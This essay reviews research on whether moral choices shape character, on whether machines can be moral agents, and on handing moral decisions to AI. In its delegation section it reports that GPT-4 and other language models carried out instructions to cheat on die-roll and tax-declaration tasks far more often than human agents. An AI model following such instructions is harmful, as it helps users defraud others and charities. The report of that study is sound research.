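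In 2016, Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies of moral identity and moral behaviour and found an average correlation of about 0.22. Of two people picked at random, the one with the stronger moral identity would behave better about 57 per cent of the time, under the usual statistical assumptions. Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures. The correlation could arise because people behave well when they think of themselves as moral, because they come to think of themselves as moral after behaving well, or both.

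Experiments should be able to separate the two, but their results conflict. In 2009, Aquino and his colleagues found that participants who wrote about themselves using words for moral traits then behaved more helpfully than those who wrote about neutral traits. Sonya Sachdeva and her colleagues used the same kind of task that year and found that it made people give less to charity. Blanken and colleagues repeated Sachdeva's work three times, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and did not confirm the effect in any of the three studies (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014).

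### Good deeds that seem to license bad ones

Sachdeva's experiment followed a 2001 study by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, who gave some participants a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. These participants were then more likely than others to express discriminatory preferences about whom to hire for an imaginary job. Psychologists have explained such results in two ways. In the theory of moral credits, a good deed raises people's opinion of themselves above the level they are comfortable with, so they feel free to do something they know is wrong. In the theory of moral credentials, the good deed changes how they interpret the next act. A man who has just rejected a sexist remark can prefer the male candidate and assume he had a good reason.

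In both Bem's theory and Monin and Miller's credentials theory, people infer a good trait from their own good deed. Bem's theory predicts that people who conclude they are fair will act fairly again. The credentials theory predicts that they will act less fairly, because they assume that a fair person's choice can't be unfair.

Monin and Miller's effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but Ferguson and colleagues report that a 2016 replication across many laboratories found an effect of only 0.15. A participant with moral credentials would show more prejudice than one without them about 73 per cent of the time if the effect were 0.87, and about 54 per cent if it were 0.15. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated another of the original experiments with 932 Americans. Some participants first had an opportunity to hire someone from a disadvantaged group.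 This made almost no difference to a later choice between candidates of different ethnicities (0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations), but in a choice between men and women it made participants less likely to express a preference that might look prejudiced (by 0.38 to 0.50).

The first attempt to combine the evidence was more favourable to moral licensing. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, Blanken and colleagues (2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31. But published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had preferred positive results. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this. One method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to −0.05, which is no licensing. Kuper and Bott thought 0.18 might still be too high and −0.05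 too low.

Ferguson and colleagues noticed a further bias in the earlier reviews, which had included only experiments in which researchers predicted licensing and had therefore left out many in which one good deed might have led to another. Their own review covered 217 effects and 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing only when researchers measured whether people went on to do something bad, such as cheating, not something good. The effect size was 0.25. Neither theory of licensing predicts this. Failing to give to charity is easier to excuse than cheating, so a good deed should license it more readily.

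### Being watched

The newest review, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offers an explanation for some of these failures. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue that licensing may depend on people's reputation with others rather than their view of themselves. Someone who has impressed an onlooker can behave slightly less well without losing the onlooker's good opinion. If this explanation is right, licensing should be strong when somebody is watching and weak otherwise. They combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants, and could tell for most of the results whether anyone had been watching.

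| Was anyone watching? | Number of effects | Participants | Licensing effect | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Partly, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

This would explain why so many recent replications have failed, since researchers often ran them online, where participants have less sense of an audience. But the last row includes only 546 people, and the plausible range for the corrected effect runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The experiments being compared may also have differed in ways other than the audience.

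A few researchers have varied the audience within one experiment. Monin and Miller found licensing whether the same or different people saw the two acts. Kirk Kristofferson and his colleagues found it only when participants performed both acts in public. When the first good deed was private, participants behaved better afterwards. We would expect something similar with wallets. Ana learns almost nothing about herself from returning a wallet in full view of the neighbour, although it may please him, whereas returning one unseen gives her a self-image to live up to.

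On this account, public good deeds should lead to licensing and private ones to consistency. Rotella and colleagues' results support the prediction about public deeds better, because the average effect of unobserved good deeds is close to zero. Some people may have behaved better after an unobserved good deed and others worse, as the self-signalling table predicts for people who differ in how confident they are in their own morality. To test this, researchers would need to measure that confidence before the first act.

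### When one good deed leads to another

The most reliable evidence of consistency comes from what salespeople call getting a foot in the door. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a large, ugly billboard with a similar message on their front lawn. About 76 per cent agreed, compared with about 17 per cent of people who had not received the first request. Nearly half agreed even when the first request had been to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. Perhaps they had concluded that they were people who help with good causes, a broader inference than Bem's theory predicts.

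Across experiments of this kind in which both requests were for some form of help, Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.44 in the direction of consistency. They found no reliable consistency after good deeds in other experiments. The difference may arise partly because participants in these experiments perform a real act and then face a larger request of the same general sort. But they may also agree to the second request because refusing has become more awkward, which would not necessarily show that they are kind.

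Psychologists have proposed many other conditions. Donnelly (2024) lists suggestions that a good deed leads to consistency if it required a sacrifice, happened long ago, or is seen as showing commitment to a value, and to licensing if it required little sacrifice, was recent, or was a step towards a goal. To unify these ideas, Daniel Effron and Paul Conway proposed that people stay consistent when a deed reminds them that morality is part of who they are. Experiments in which people write about their own moral traits should be a good test of this proposal, but their results conflict. When Rotella and Pat Barclay repeated the experiment behind the claim about recent deeds, participants who recalled a recent good deed gave more to charity, contrary to the claim. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that no current theory readily explains the whole pattern.

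For now, we can most confidently expect consistency when someone who has agreed to a small helpful request then receives a larger one. Licensing is most likely when someone who saw the good deed is still watching, or when the person has a chance to do something mildly wrong. If Ana returns a wallet on an empty street, the experiments give little reason to predict either effect.

### Dishonesty that grows

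Bad choices might shape people more than good ones. In 2016, Neil Garrett and his colleagues reported an experiment in which 80 adults advised an unseen partner about how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some rounds, participants earned more if their partner overestimated the amount, and their exaggerations grew as the rounds went on. When lying helped the partner at their own expense, participants still lied, but their lies did not grow.

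The researchers also scanned some participants' brains. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to dishonesty as participants repeated it, and when the response dropped more, the next lie tended to grow more. Garrett and colleagues concluded that people adapt emotionally to their own dishonesty. Many observers expect something similar, as they did of Paige, the thief on the bus. But amygdala activity does not identify a particular feeling, and participants could also have lied more because they were learning that lying had no consequences for them.

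Later evidence about bad deeds mostly suggests the opposite. Ferguson and colleagues combined 132 effects from experiments in which 14,443 participants did, remembered or imagined something bad before a second moral choice. The participants then did more good than others did, by 0.27 standard deviations, as if to make amends. One bad deed did not reliably lead to another in any set of conditions.

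These experiments do not refute Garrett and colleagues, because most of them involved one bad deed followed by one choice. A person who has just remembered hurting a friend feels guilty and has an obvious chance to do something kind. Someone who exaggerates by a few pence in round after round may never feel guilty enough to stop. If dishonesty does escalate, it probably does so through a series of small, profitable, similar acts. The twin sister who padded her expenses every month for twenty years fits this description.

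### How far choices change the chooser

The constitutive claim is about character, but most of these experiments measured only what people did a few minutes later. A student who cheats slightly more after a good deed has not acquired a fairly lasting disposition to cheat, and a householder who accepts a billboard has not become a public-spirited person. The absence of a reliable effect is equally weak evidence against the claim, because Aristotle expected character to form over years of practice, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to behave honestly for twenty years.

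The experiments are also a poor test of whether *choices* form character, because researchers arrange the first act so that nearly everyone does it. People hardly have to decide anything to reject an openly sexist statement or write a story with the word "kind" in it. Ana, by contrast, gives up money she could have kept. If her choice matters because she resisted temptation, a study without temptation cannot detect the effect. But researchers have good reason to limit the first choice. If participants chose freely, those who behaved well at first would probably behave well later, and it would be hard to tell whether their first choice had made them better or had only shown what they were already like.

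Self-signalling better supports the idea that people learn who they are by choosing. Quattrone and Tversky's students behaved as if they were using their own conduct to learn about themselves. This learning need not change anyone's character, and it may be mistaken. Any student with a bad heart who bore the cold by effort and felt reassured was wrong. But if an earlier choice leads Ana to believe that she is honest, and she then returns a wallet because she doesn't want to let herself down, the earlier choice has contributed to the later one. If this continues for long enough, she may stop thinking about her self-image and return wallets because they belong to other people. Her choices would then have helped make her honest in Aristotle's sense, although the experiments have not followed anyone that far.

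## The argument that a machine's moral decisions cannot be its own

Returning a wallet might help make Ana honest because she remembers returning it, cares what kind of person she is, and will be the same person if she finds another. It is much less clear that a machine could be related to its past decisions in this way.

Robert Sparrow argues that machines cannot be moral. He is concerned with systems such as driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which may have to make life-and-death decisions when no person has time to step in. Some people want to write rules for these decisions in advance or keep a human supervisor on hand, and others would rather not use AI for them at all. Sparrow's argument is against those who hope to build artificial moral agents, machines that identify and resolve moral questions themselves. Designers might program a moral theory into such a machine or train it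 on people's moral judgments, but he thinks neither method could work.

### Adam, Brian and Charles

Sparrow begins with a machine that only gives advice. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent much of his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. He left no instructions, so Adam, his only child, has to decide. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and is torn. A friend reminds him of an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics experts would advise. Adam does what the app suggests and sleeps well that night.

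Brian uses an app that an accountant recommended to work out what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. Charles's car is making a funny noise, and he takes the advice of an engineer at a garage that a friend trusts. Sparrow sees nothing wrong with either man's conduct, but he calls Adam's conduct a caricature of moral reasoning. If the engineer turns out to be wrong, Charles can tell himself that he made a sensible choice. If Adam later feels that he chose wrongly, having used the best app available will not comfort him, because his remorse will be about his own decision.

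Sparrow's explanation, taken from Raimond Gaita, is that anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Unlike Peter Winch, Sparrow does not infer that two people in Adam's position could decide differently and both be right, so the objections to Winch's account of Captain Vere do not automatically count against him.

The three cases differ in other ways, though. If Brian's family would lose their home because of a wrong answer from the app, he too looks careless for not checking it. Sparrow can accept this, because he thinks a practical decision may also have a moral side. Only Brian can then decide the moral side, but anybody could still do the sum. Adam's case is more awkward for Sparrow. Adam would look much less foolish if he had questioned the app's answer all night before accepting it, and just as foolish if he had obeyed a panel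 of human experts without thinking. So his mistake may be that he stopped thinking, not that he consulted a machine.

### Advice from something that has not lived

Sparrow agrees that asking for advice can be a way of taking a moral decision seriously. Doctors can tell Adam what his father's life would be like, and a philosopher can explain expected utility to him. The value of such help doesn't depend on who gives it. But Sparrow thinks that the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice:

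1. The weight of such advice depends partly on the adviser's life, and on whether she stands behind her words.
2. A machine has no life of this kind, and no expressive face or body in which people could see that it was serious.
3. So a machine has no moral authority, and its advice can guide people only in the way a book can.

Sparrow remarks that the same sentiment can be profound when an admirable person expresses it and banal when printed on a tea towel. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies that someone might read a tea towel, think about the message and decide to live by it. This is true of a message whose merits the reader can judge for herself, but less so of an assurance that Adam will be able to live with his decision, which is worth little from anyone who doesn't know what that is like.

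The comparison with books weakens the case for machines less than Sparrow intends. A memoir by a woman who ended her father's treatment could have considerable authority for Adam, because she lived through what she describes. The problem with Adam's app is that it combines the views of many people, none of whom has considered his case or would answer for the result.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument to factual claims. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it. In his example, a two-year-old says that the house is on fire but has no idea that people should therefore leave, so she doesn't really mean what she says. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that if machines cannot be responsible for anything, they cannot assert anything, and that a machine's output gives people a reason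 to believe something only if some person accepts responsibility for it.

Brian's mortgage app now needs someone to vouch for it too, but the contrast between Adam and Brian remains. The company that made Brian's app can vouch for its arithmetic, while the makers of Adam's app can vouch only that it matches the opinions of experts. That doesn't establish what Adam should do about his father.

### Remorse and the ownership of a decision

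An artificial moral agent would make decisions instead of just giving advice. Sparrow's argument against this possibility does not depend on his view of advice:

1. A moral decision is someone's own only if it makes sense to suppose that she might feel remorse for it.
2. That makes sense only if people can distinguish real remorse from a false show of it.
3. People do this by means of one another's faces, voices and bodies, and by living alongside one another.
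4. Machines have no such bodies and no such place in people's lives.
5. So a machine's moral decisions are not its own.

The first premise requires the capacity for remorse, whether or not anyone feels it. A torturer who feels no remorse still owns what he did, because he is the kind of being who could come to regret it. Sparrow thinks a machine could be this kind of being only if it made sense to say that guilt might blight its "life", that forgiveness might transform it, or that people might pity it for having become a wrongdoer. Sparrow and Flenady ask what it would mean for something that looks like a filing cabinet to feel remorse, and how anyone who tried to punish it would know whether they had succeeded.

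The second and third premises are easier to doubt. A woman who can move only her eyes after a stroke may feel remorse that nobody can see. Sparrow could answer that she belongs to a species whose faces and voices give the word "remorse" its meaning. But engineers might one day build robots that have expressive faces and share people's homes for decades. Sparrow holds that no output from a machine could remove the doubt about what is going on inside it, which would include a robot's facial expressions. If an expressive body and a shared life would be enough, his argument rules out only machines that lack them. Otherwise, he needs another reason for thinking that machines cannot feel remorse.

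Sparrow suspects that if a machine established itself among people in this way, it would be unclear whether it was a machine. If he is right, it would not be a clear counterexample to the claim that machines cannot be moral, but engineers might still build something that can be. Sparrow and Flenady themselves call the detail of the argument "properly controversial", because it conflicts with a long philosophical tradition that denies any necessary connection between mental states and bodily expression.

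### What Sparrow concedes, and whom he blames

Sparrow accepts that machines will have to act in morally charged situations. Their choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect, and engineers can make them better at achieving set goals. So he can prefer a car that avoids pedestrians to one that doesn't. He denies only that the car has made a moral decision. The people who design or use it have made one, and they are responsible for what it does, even in situations they could not anticipate. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use the machine if the stakes are high enough.

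This could be hard on a user who had no way of preventing an accident. Sparrow and Flenady themselves count it as a problem if people are unfairly blamed for things they could not control. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare such users to dog owners, who can be responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them. They also discuss a proposal to make every user of a driverless car pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the harm the cars cause. That would compensate victims, but it would not satisfy people who want a particular person to be punished.

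### Hal, who knows Adam

Gogoshin retells Adam's story with a different machine. Hal is an AI that has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. He thinks of tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. He then realises that he knew his father best and that Hal, in turn, knows him best. Adam takes Hal's advice about what he should do, given his own values and his father's, and accepts that the responsibility is still his. Gogoshin expects that most people will not criticise him.

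The story is a good challenge to the first premise of Sparrow's argument about advice. Hal's advice is useful because of what Hal knows about Adam's life, and Hal doesn't need a life of its own to know it. But the story doesn't affect the argument about agency, because Adam makes the decision.

It also confuses what Adam would do with what he should do. If he has always avoided painful conversations, Hal may predict that he will choose whatever ends this one soonest. His father's record is no clearer, since Zack argues for the three strangers in his books but has put his family first in his life. If Sartre was right that his student could find out how much he loved his mother only by staying with her, Adam's past may not contain the answer.

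The first of Gogoshin's three further points is that people usually do wrong through weakness of will, selfishness or inattention, rather than ignorance of what is right. A machine may be more likely than a person to follow its own advice. This is a reason to want such machines, but it doesn't challenge any of Sparrow's premises, since he already accepts that machines can be good at pursuing goals.

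Gogoshin also questions whether trust requires remorse. People tend to trust those who can feel remorse, because imagining guilt deters such people from wrongdoing and feeling it reforms them. A machine might notice what matters morally, and act on it, without feeling anything. This possibility is relevant to the first premise of the argument about agency but doesn't refute it, because people can have good reasons to rely on something whose decisions are not its own, such as a guide dog or a smoke alarm.

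Engineers have tried to reproduce some of the effects of guilt. Formosa and Ryan describe a design for military robots by Ronald Arkin and his colleagues, in which one module can tighten the robot's constraints based on what its actions have caused. This might stop a robot from repeating a mistake, which is one thing remorse does for people. But for Gaita, remorse also involves recognising what one has done to somebody, and a robot could become slower to fire without recognising this.

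Finally, Gogoshin argues that human values also come partly from outside. Ana owes part of her honesty to her mother, and if Galen Strawson is right, nobody chooses all of her own values. This is a reply to people who think machines cannot be moral agents because they cannot author their own values. It doesn't affect Sparrow's two arguments, which do not rely on a premise about authorship, but it is a bigger problem for his Aristotelian allies.

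### The Aristotelian objection

For Aristotle, an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and she knows the particulars of what she is doing. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, use this definition to argue that artificial moral agents are impossible:

1. A moral agent must be able to act voluntarily.
2. To act voluntarily is to act from one's own desires, knowing the purpose of the act.
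3. A machine has no desires and doesn't understand what it is doing. People set its goals, and it works out only the means.
4. So a machine cannot be a moral agent.

They think a machine's operations are closer to what people do under force or in ignorance than to voluntary acts. They also distinguish morality from chess, because winning is a limited goal outside the player, and someone can be good at chess without being good in any other way. A voluntary act reflects on the whole person, so if Ana keeps the wallet, it reflects on her character and not just on her skill at one activity.

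Gogoshin's point about outside influences weakens the claim that a machine cannot be an agent because people set its goals. Sison and Redín can reply that Ana had desires before her mother began to train them, while a machine has none to train. This is a better objection, but the argument then depends on whether machines can want or understand anything, rather than on where their goals come from.

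Sison and Redín add that freedom requires being able to do evil as well as good, so an agent that could not behave badly would probably not be acting voluntarily. By that standard, a woman who could never bring herself to betray a friend would probably not be loyal voluntarily, yet she is no less a moral agent. Her agency depends on why she cannot betray the friend. They also object that existing machines handle only a single domain such as chess, but this is out of date now that the same language model can discuss chess, medicine and a user's quarrel with her sister.

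### A less demanding kind of moral agent

Much of this dispute arises because people use "moral agent" to mean different things. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the philosopher James Moor's classification, which Formosa and Ryan also use.

| Moor's category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its operation has morally significant effects | A kettle that can burn someone |
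| Implicit ethical agent | Its design makes it behave safely or reliably | A cash machine that pays out the right sum |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents moral considerations and acts on them | A car that weighs lives in a crash |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | An adult human being |

Formosa and Ryan mainly defend building explicit ethical agents, and only for some purposes. Their simplest example is a driverless car programmed to treat maximising happiness as right, so when it cannot avoid a crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They think engineers could probably build a crude version already, but leave open whether anyone should.

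Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue that people need safe machines, not moral ones. Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough when a machine could rescue someone by acting, when it must choose between two people's safety, or when safety conflicts with something else, as when a patient refuses her medicine. They add that a computer may have time to weigh moral considerations in the fraction of a second in which a human driver would act on instinct.

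Sison and Redín reply that machines face such choices only because people put them in that position, and that laws could forbid this or require a human to stay in charge. That is true, but if driverless cars would save thousands of lives, there is also a moral objection to keeping them off the roads.

Formosa and Ryan can be right about all this without refuting Sparrow. They set aside whether machines could be conscious, and he allows that machines can pursue moral goals. The two sides disagree about whether a car that pursues a moral goal is acting morally. Sison and Redín think it is just following an algorithm that happens to contain a moral rule, like Aristotle's writer who produces a grammatical sentence without knowing grammar.

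### Agents without feelings and answers without commitment

More recent work has focused on what a machine would need to be a full moral agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. This requires being able to act, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. Semler argues that something could meet these requirements without being conscious, meaning without having experiences that feel like something.

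The argument about action starts from the standard view that acting intentionally involves beliefs, desires and intentions. These states often have no particular feel. For example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but she need not feel a craving for it. Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so the examples alone don't show that something that had never felt anything could have beliefs or desires. Semler therefore also appeals to the leading theories of belief and desire, most of which define these states by what they represent or what they do. Semler does not claim that any existing AI system is a moral agent.

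If Semler is right, the first premise of Sparrow's argument about agency is false, because something could be responsible for a decision without being able to feel remorse. The disagreement is largely about what responsibility involves. An unfeeling machine might be capable of responsibility if that means answering for its reasons and changing in response to criticism, but it could not be if responsibility means being able to be troubled by the wrong it has done.

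Someone who rejects Sparrow's argument may still want a person to decide about Zack. Semler argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* that even if developers built moral agents without feelings, people would have grounds to reserve certain decisions for humans, because the machines would differ from them in moral status and emotion.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) reaches a conclusion like Sparrow's without relying on faces or bodies. Keshet holds that responsible agents must be able to treat their acts as their own commitments and that their thoughts must mean something to them. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and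 the program running it then usually picks one partly at random.

Suppose Adam asks a language model his question ten times, and seven answers favour treating his father while three oppose it. If a friend gave him these answers on ten consecutive days, he could ask her which she really believed, and she would have to defend some and withdraw others. But it is hard to see what would make any of the model's ten answers its own view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that models can generate answers from incompatible moral perspectives and do not have one stable standpoint.

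Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. But a model could give Adam the same answer every time and defend it well, and then the case against it would rest on the claim that its words mean nothing to it. Keshet supports this claim with John Searle's and Stevan Harnad's arguments that manipulating symbols does not produce understanding, but many philosophers reject those arguments. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with no part played by the model's own outputs. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward or penalise the model's own answers. A model's earlier outputs can therefore help shape its later ones, though this doesn't show that the model is committed to anything.

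### A history or only a log

Sparrow's arguments about advice and agency both refer to a life, which raises the question of whether a machine with a lasting memory would have one. Suppose a hospital uses a system to allocate intensive-care beds. The system permanently records each decision and what happened to the patient, and it consults this record before deciding again.

Its past decisions would then affect its later ones, as the twin sisters' did. It might also become a better adviser. If it had recorded how thousands of families felt a year after a decision like Adam's, it could give him information that few people have. Sparrow would probably class this as factual information, which he agrees can help, but the system would still lack the experience of losing a father.

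Having a record of a decision is not enough to own it under Sparrow's test. If the hospital deleted the entry for a patient who died because of a bad decision, nobody would think that the system had been forgiven. If engineers copied the whole record into a second system, that system would have an account of decisions it had never made. Similarly, Ana might be horrified by something she read in her sister's diary, but she could not feel remorse for it.

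People can also have a history they don't remember. A driver who runs over a child and loses her memory in the accident has still run over the child. Sparrow requires that the past be something its owner has to answer for and live with.

A system could come closer to this if its past decisions changed what it noticed in new cases, without its having to look them up. It would come closer still if nobody could copy or reset it, and if people who had dealt with it for years held it accountable for what it had done and saw it try to make amends. With the record-keeping system, the dead patient's family would have to ask the hospital for an apology. A system that met all these conditions would have some of the individuality, and some of the place in other people's lives, that Sparrow finds missing in machines. Semler might regard this as evidence of moral agency, depending on what else the system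 could do. Sparrow would still ask whether its attempts to make amends expressed remorse or only appeared to.

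## What happens when people hand moral decisions to AI

Suppose Ana can't decide whether to move her sick father into a nursing home. She describes the situation to an AI system, it recommends the move, and she signs the forms. Perhaps the system can't own this decision, but Ana has still done something that matters a great deal to her father. If choices help form character, she may have missed a chance to form hers. Her father may also draw conclusions about her from how she made the decision, if people judge one another by their choices.

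### Moral deskilling

In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned that new technologies could cause moral deskilling, in which people lose moral skills because they stop using them. She compared this to the way automation devalued the skills of machinists and other craftsmen in the twentieth century. Her reasoning was roughly this:

1. People acquire moral skills, such as noticing what a situation requires of them, through practice.
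2. They need these skills to become wise in practical matters and to develop a good character.
3. If machines make more of their moral decisions, they will practise less.
4. So they may lose the skills, and their characters may suffer.

Anyone who accepts Aristotle's account of habit has reason to accept the first two steps. The third is less certain, because a nurse who no longer has to decide which patient gets a bed may spend more time with frightened families, which also takes moral skill. Vallor thought that technology could also help people develop moral skills, but she doubted that the market was pushing it that way.

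Losing moral skill can do harm even if a machine is always available to help, because people have to recognise a moral problem before they can ask about it. People who rely on calculators can still see when they have a sum to do, but moral problems are often harder to recognise. If Ana stopped noticing that her father was ashamed of needing help, she would not think to ask a machine about it. She would also be a poor judge of any advice that ignored his shame.

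The effect on a person's character must depend on how often she hands moral decisions to AI. If character takes years to form, consulting an AI once will hardly change hers, but if she did it whenever she was torn, she would regularly practice deferring to a machine.

There seems to be no study that has followed people's moral skills over years of using AI. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and spotting a growth on a screen is very different from a moral skill such as noticing that somebody is ashamed.

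Advice could also give people more practice. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed an artificial moral adviser, a machine that advises a person on a moral question but leaves the decision to her. It would gather facts and tell her what follows from her own values. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer a machine that asks questions, as Socrates did. If such a machine asked Ana what her father feared most about leaving home, she might go and ask him, and so think harder about the decision than she would have alone. The deskilling argument applies most strongly to people who accept a verdict and stop thinking, as Adam did when his father was in a coma.

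### The dignity argument

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing grave decisions to AI can degrade people even if the machine decides exactly as human experts would. She is mainly concerned with those whose roles give them duties to particular people, such as judges and doctors. For the person whose life is at stake, her argument is:

1. People owe one another recognition respect, which is the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent.
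2. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That person must appreciate what it will mean for this particular life, endorse it and take responsibility for it.
3. An AI system cannot do this, and a judge who merely reports its output does not do it.
4. So a defendant whom a machine sentences does not receive the respect he is owed, even if the sentence is correct.

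Susienka thinks that the judge loses something too, because having to apply a harsh law to the man in front of her gives her a reason to keep asking whether the law is just. She fears that if judges and citizens leave such decisions to machines, they will stop feeling responsible for their society and lose the abilities they would need to change it. Vallor has a similar worry, but Susienka adds that exercising these abilities is part of living with dignity.

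Many defendants don't receive this respect from people either. A tired judge with a long list of cases may sentence a man without looking up. Susienka could reply that the judge was at least capable of showing him respect, whereas a machine never could be. Her argument is harder to apply when the machine is more accurate than the judge. She supposes that both would reach the same decision, which isolates the value of having a human decide but doesn't tell us how many more mistakes we should accept for it. A man facing life in prison might reasonably give up some of this respect for a lower risk of an unjust sentence.

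The argument is more persuasive about Ana's father. Even if the nursing home is the best place for him, he would probably rather hear that from a daughter who lay awake over the decision than from one passing on a recommendation.

Susienka doubts that it is enough to have a person approve the machine's recommendations, because people under pressure to save time will rarely overrule it. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that the person approving may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly control. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and that public debate should decide which cases.

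*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) adds that conscience makes people spend longer on decisions for which others could judge them morally, and that people who run AI systems can escape guilt by treating the program as if it were morally responsible. If that is right, people who delegate moral decisions to AI may not only think less about them but also behave worse.

### Dishonesty through delegation

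*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with a task in which people can profit by lying. In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reports higher than the actual rolls earned them more. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed by writing a rule for each face of the die, choosing a set of example reports to train it, or setting a dial with seven positions between accuracy and profit.

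| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| By writing rules | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples | Choosing the set with accurate reports | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever delegation method they were given, and they were about as honest as the people who delegated in the first study.

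People now usually instruct AI in ordinary language, so the researchers also asked 390 participants to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. They did not reliably ask for more cheating from machines than from people.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment that gave the same written instructions to GPT-4, a language model, and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. Both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of the people obeyed, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4.

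A tax task gave a similar result. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of what they declared to the Red Cross. Those who wrote instructions wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income on average, and a human agent to declare 85 per cent. When told to cheat fully, 26 per cent of human agents obeyed, compared with 61 per cent of machine responses.

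Köbis and colleagues then repeated the dishonest die-roll requests with GPT-4 and three other models, adding various warnings. The most effective was an outright ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's request. The three other models still usually cheated when given a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates may be out of date. The findings about the dial and the examples do not depend on language models, because the machines in those studies ran simple algorithms.

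### Whether vague instructions protect self-image

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people often avoid cheating because they would have to see themselves as dishonest, and that vague instructions to a machine weaken this deterrent. The same prediction follows from self-signalling theory. Someone who writes a rule to report a six whenever she rolls a one has clear evidence of her own dishonesty, but if she only turns a dial towards profit, she can tell herself that she didn't know what the machine would do.

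The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, partly because the researchers had to define honesty differently for each method. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so about 14 per cent of participants would have seemed honest if everyone had chosen at random, which is close to the proportion the researchers found. But participants did not choose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated to the fullest extent. That is more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial, and about twice what chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls themselves.

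People who set the dial therefore did ask for dishonest profit, but they may have felt free to do so partly because a researcher who supplies a setting called "maximize profit" seems to be permitting its use. Vagueness also can't explain why honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent among those who wrote rules, since their instructions were explicit. The researchers had not expected that fall. Participants who wrote in ordinary language could be as vague as they liked, yet they asked for cheating about as often as those who wrote rules.

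The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern. A better test would offer people a free preview of what each setting on the dial would report. If those who wanted the money avoided the preview, that would suggest they were protecting their opinion of themselves.

People may feel guilty about delegating to AI. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people imagined having AI write birthday cards, love letters and other emotional messages. They expected to feel guiltier than if they had written the messages themselves, perhaps because they would know they were presenting a machine's words as their own.

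### What others infer from delegation

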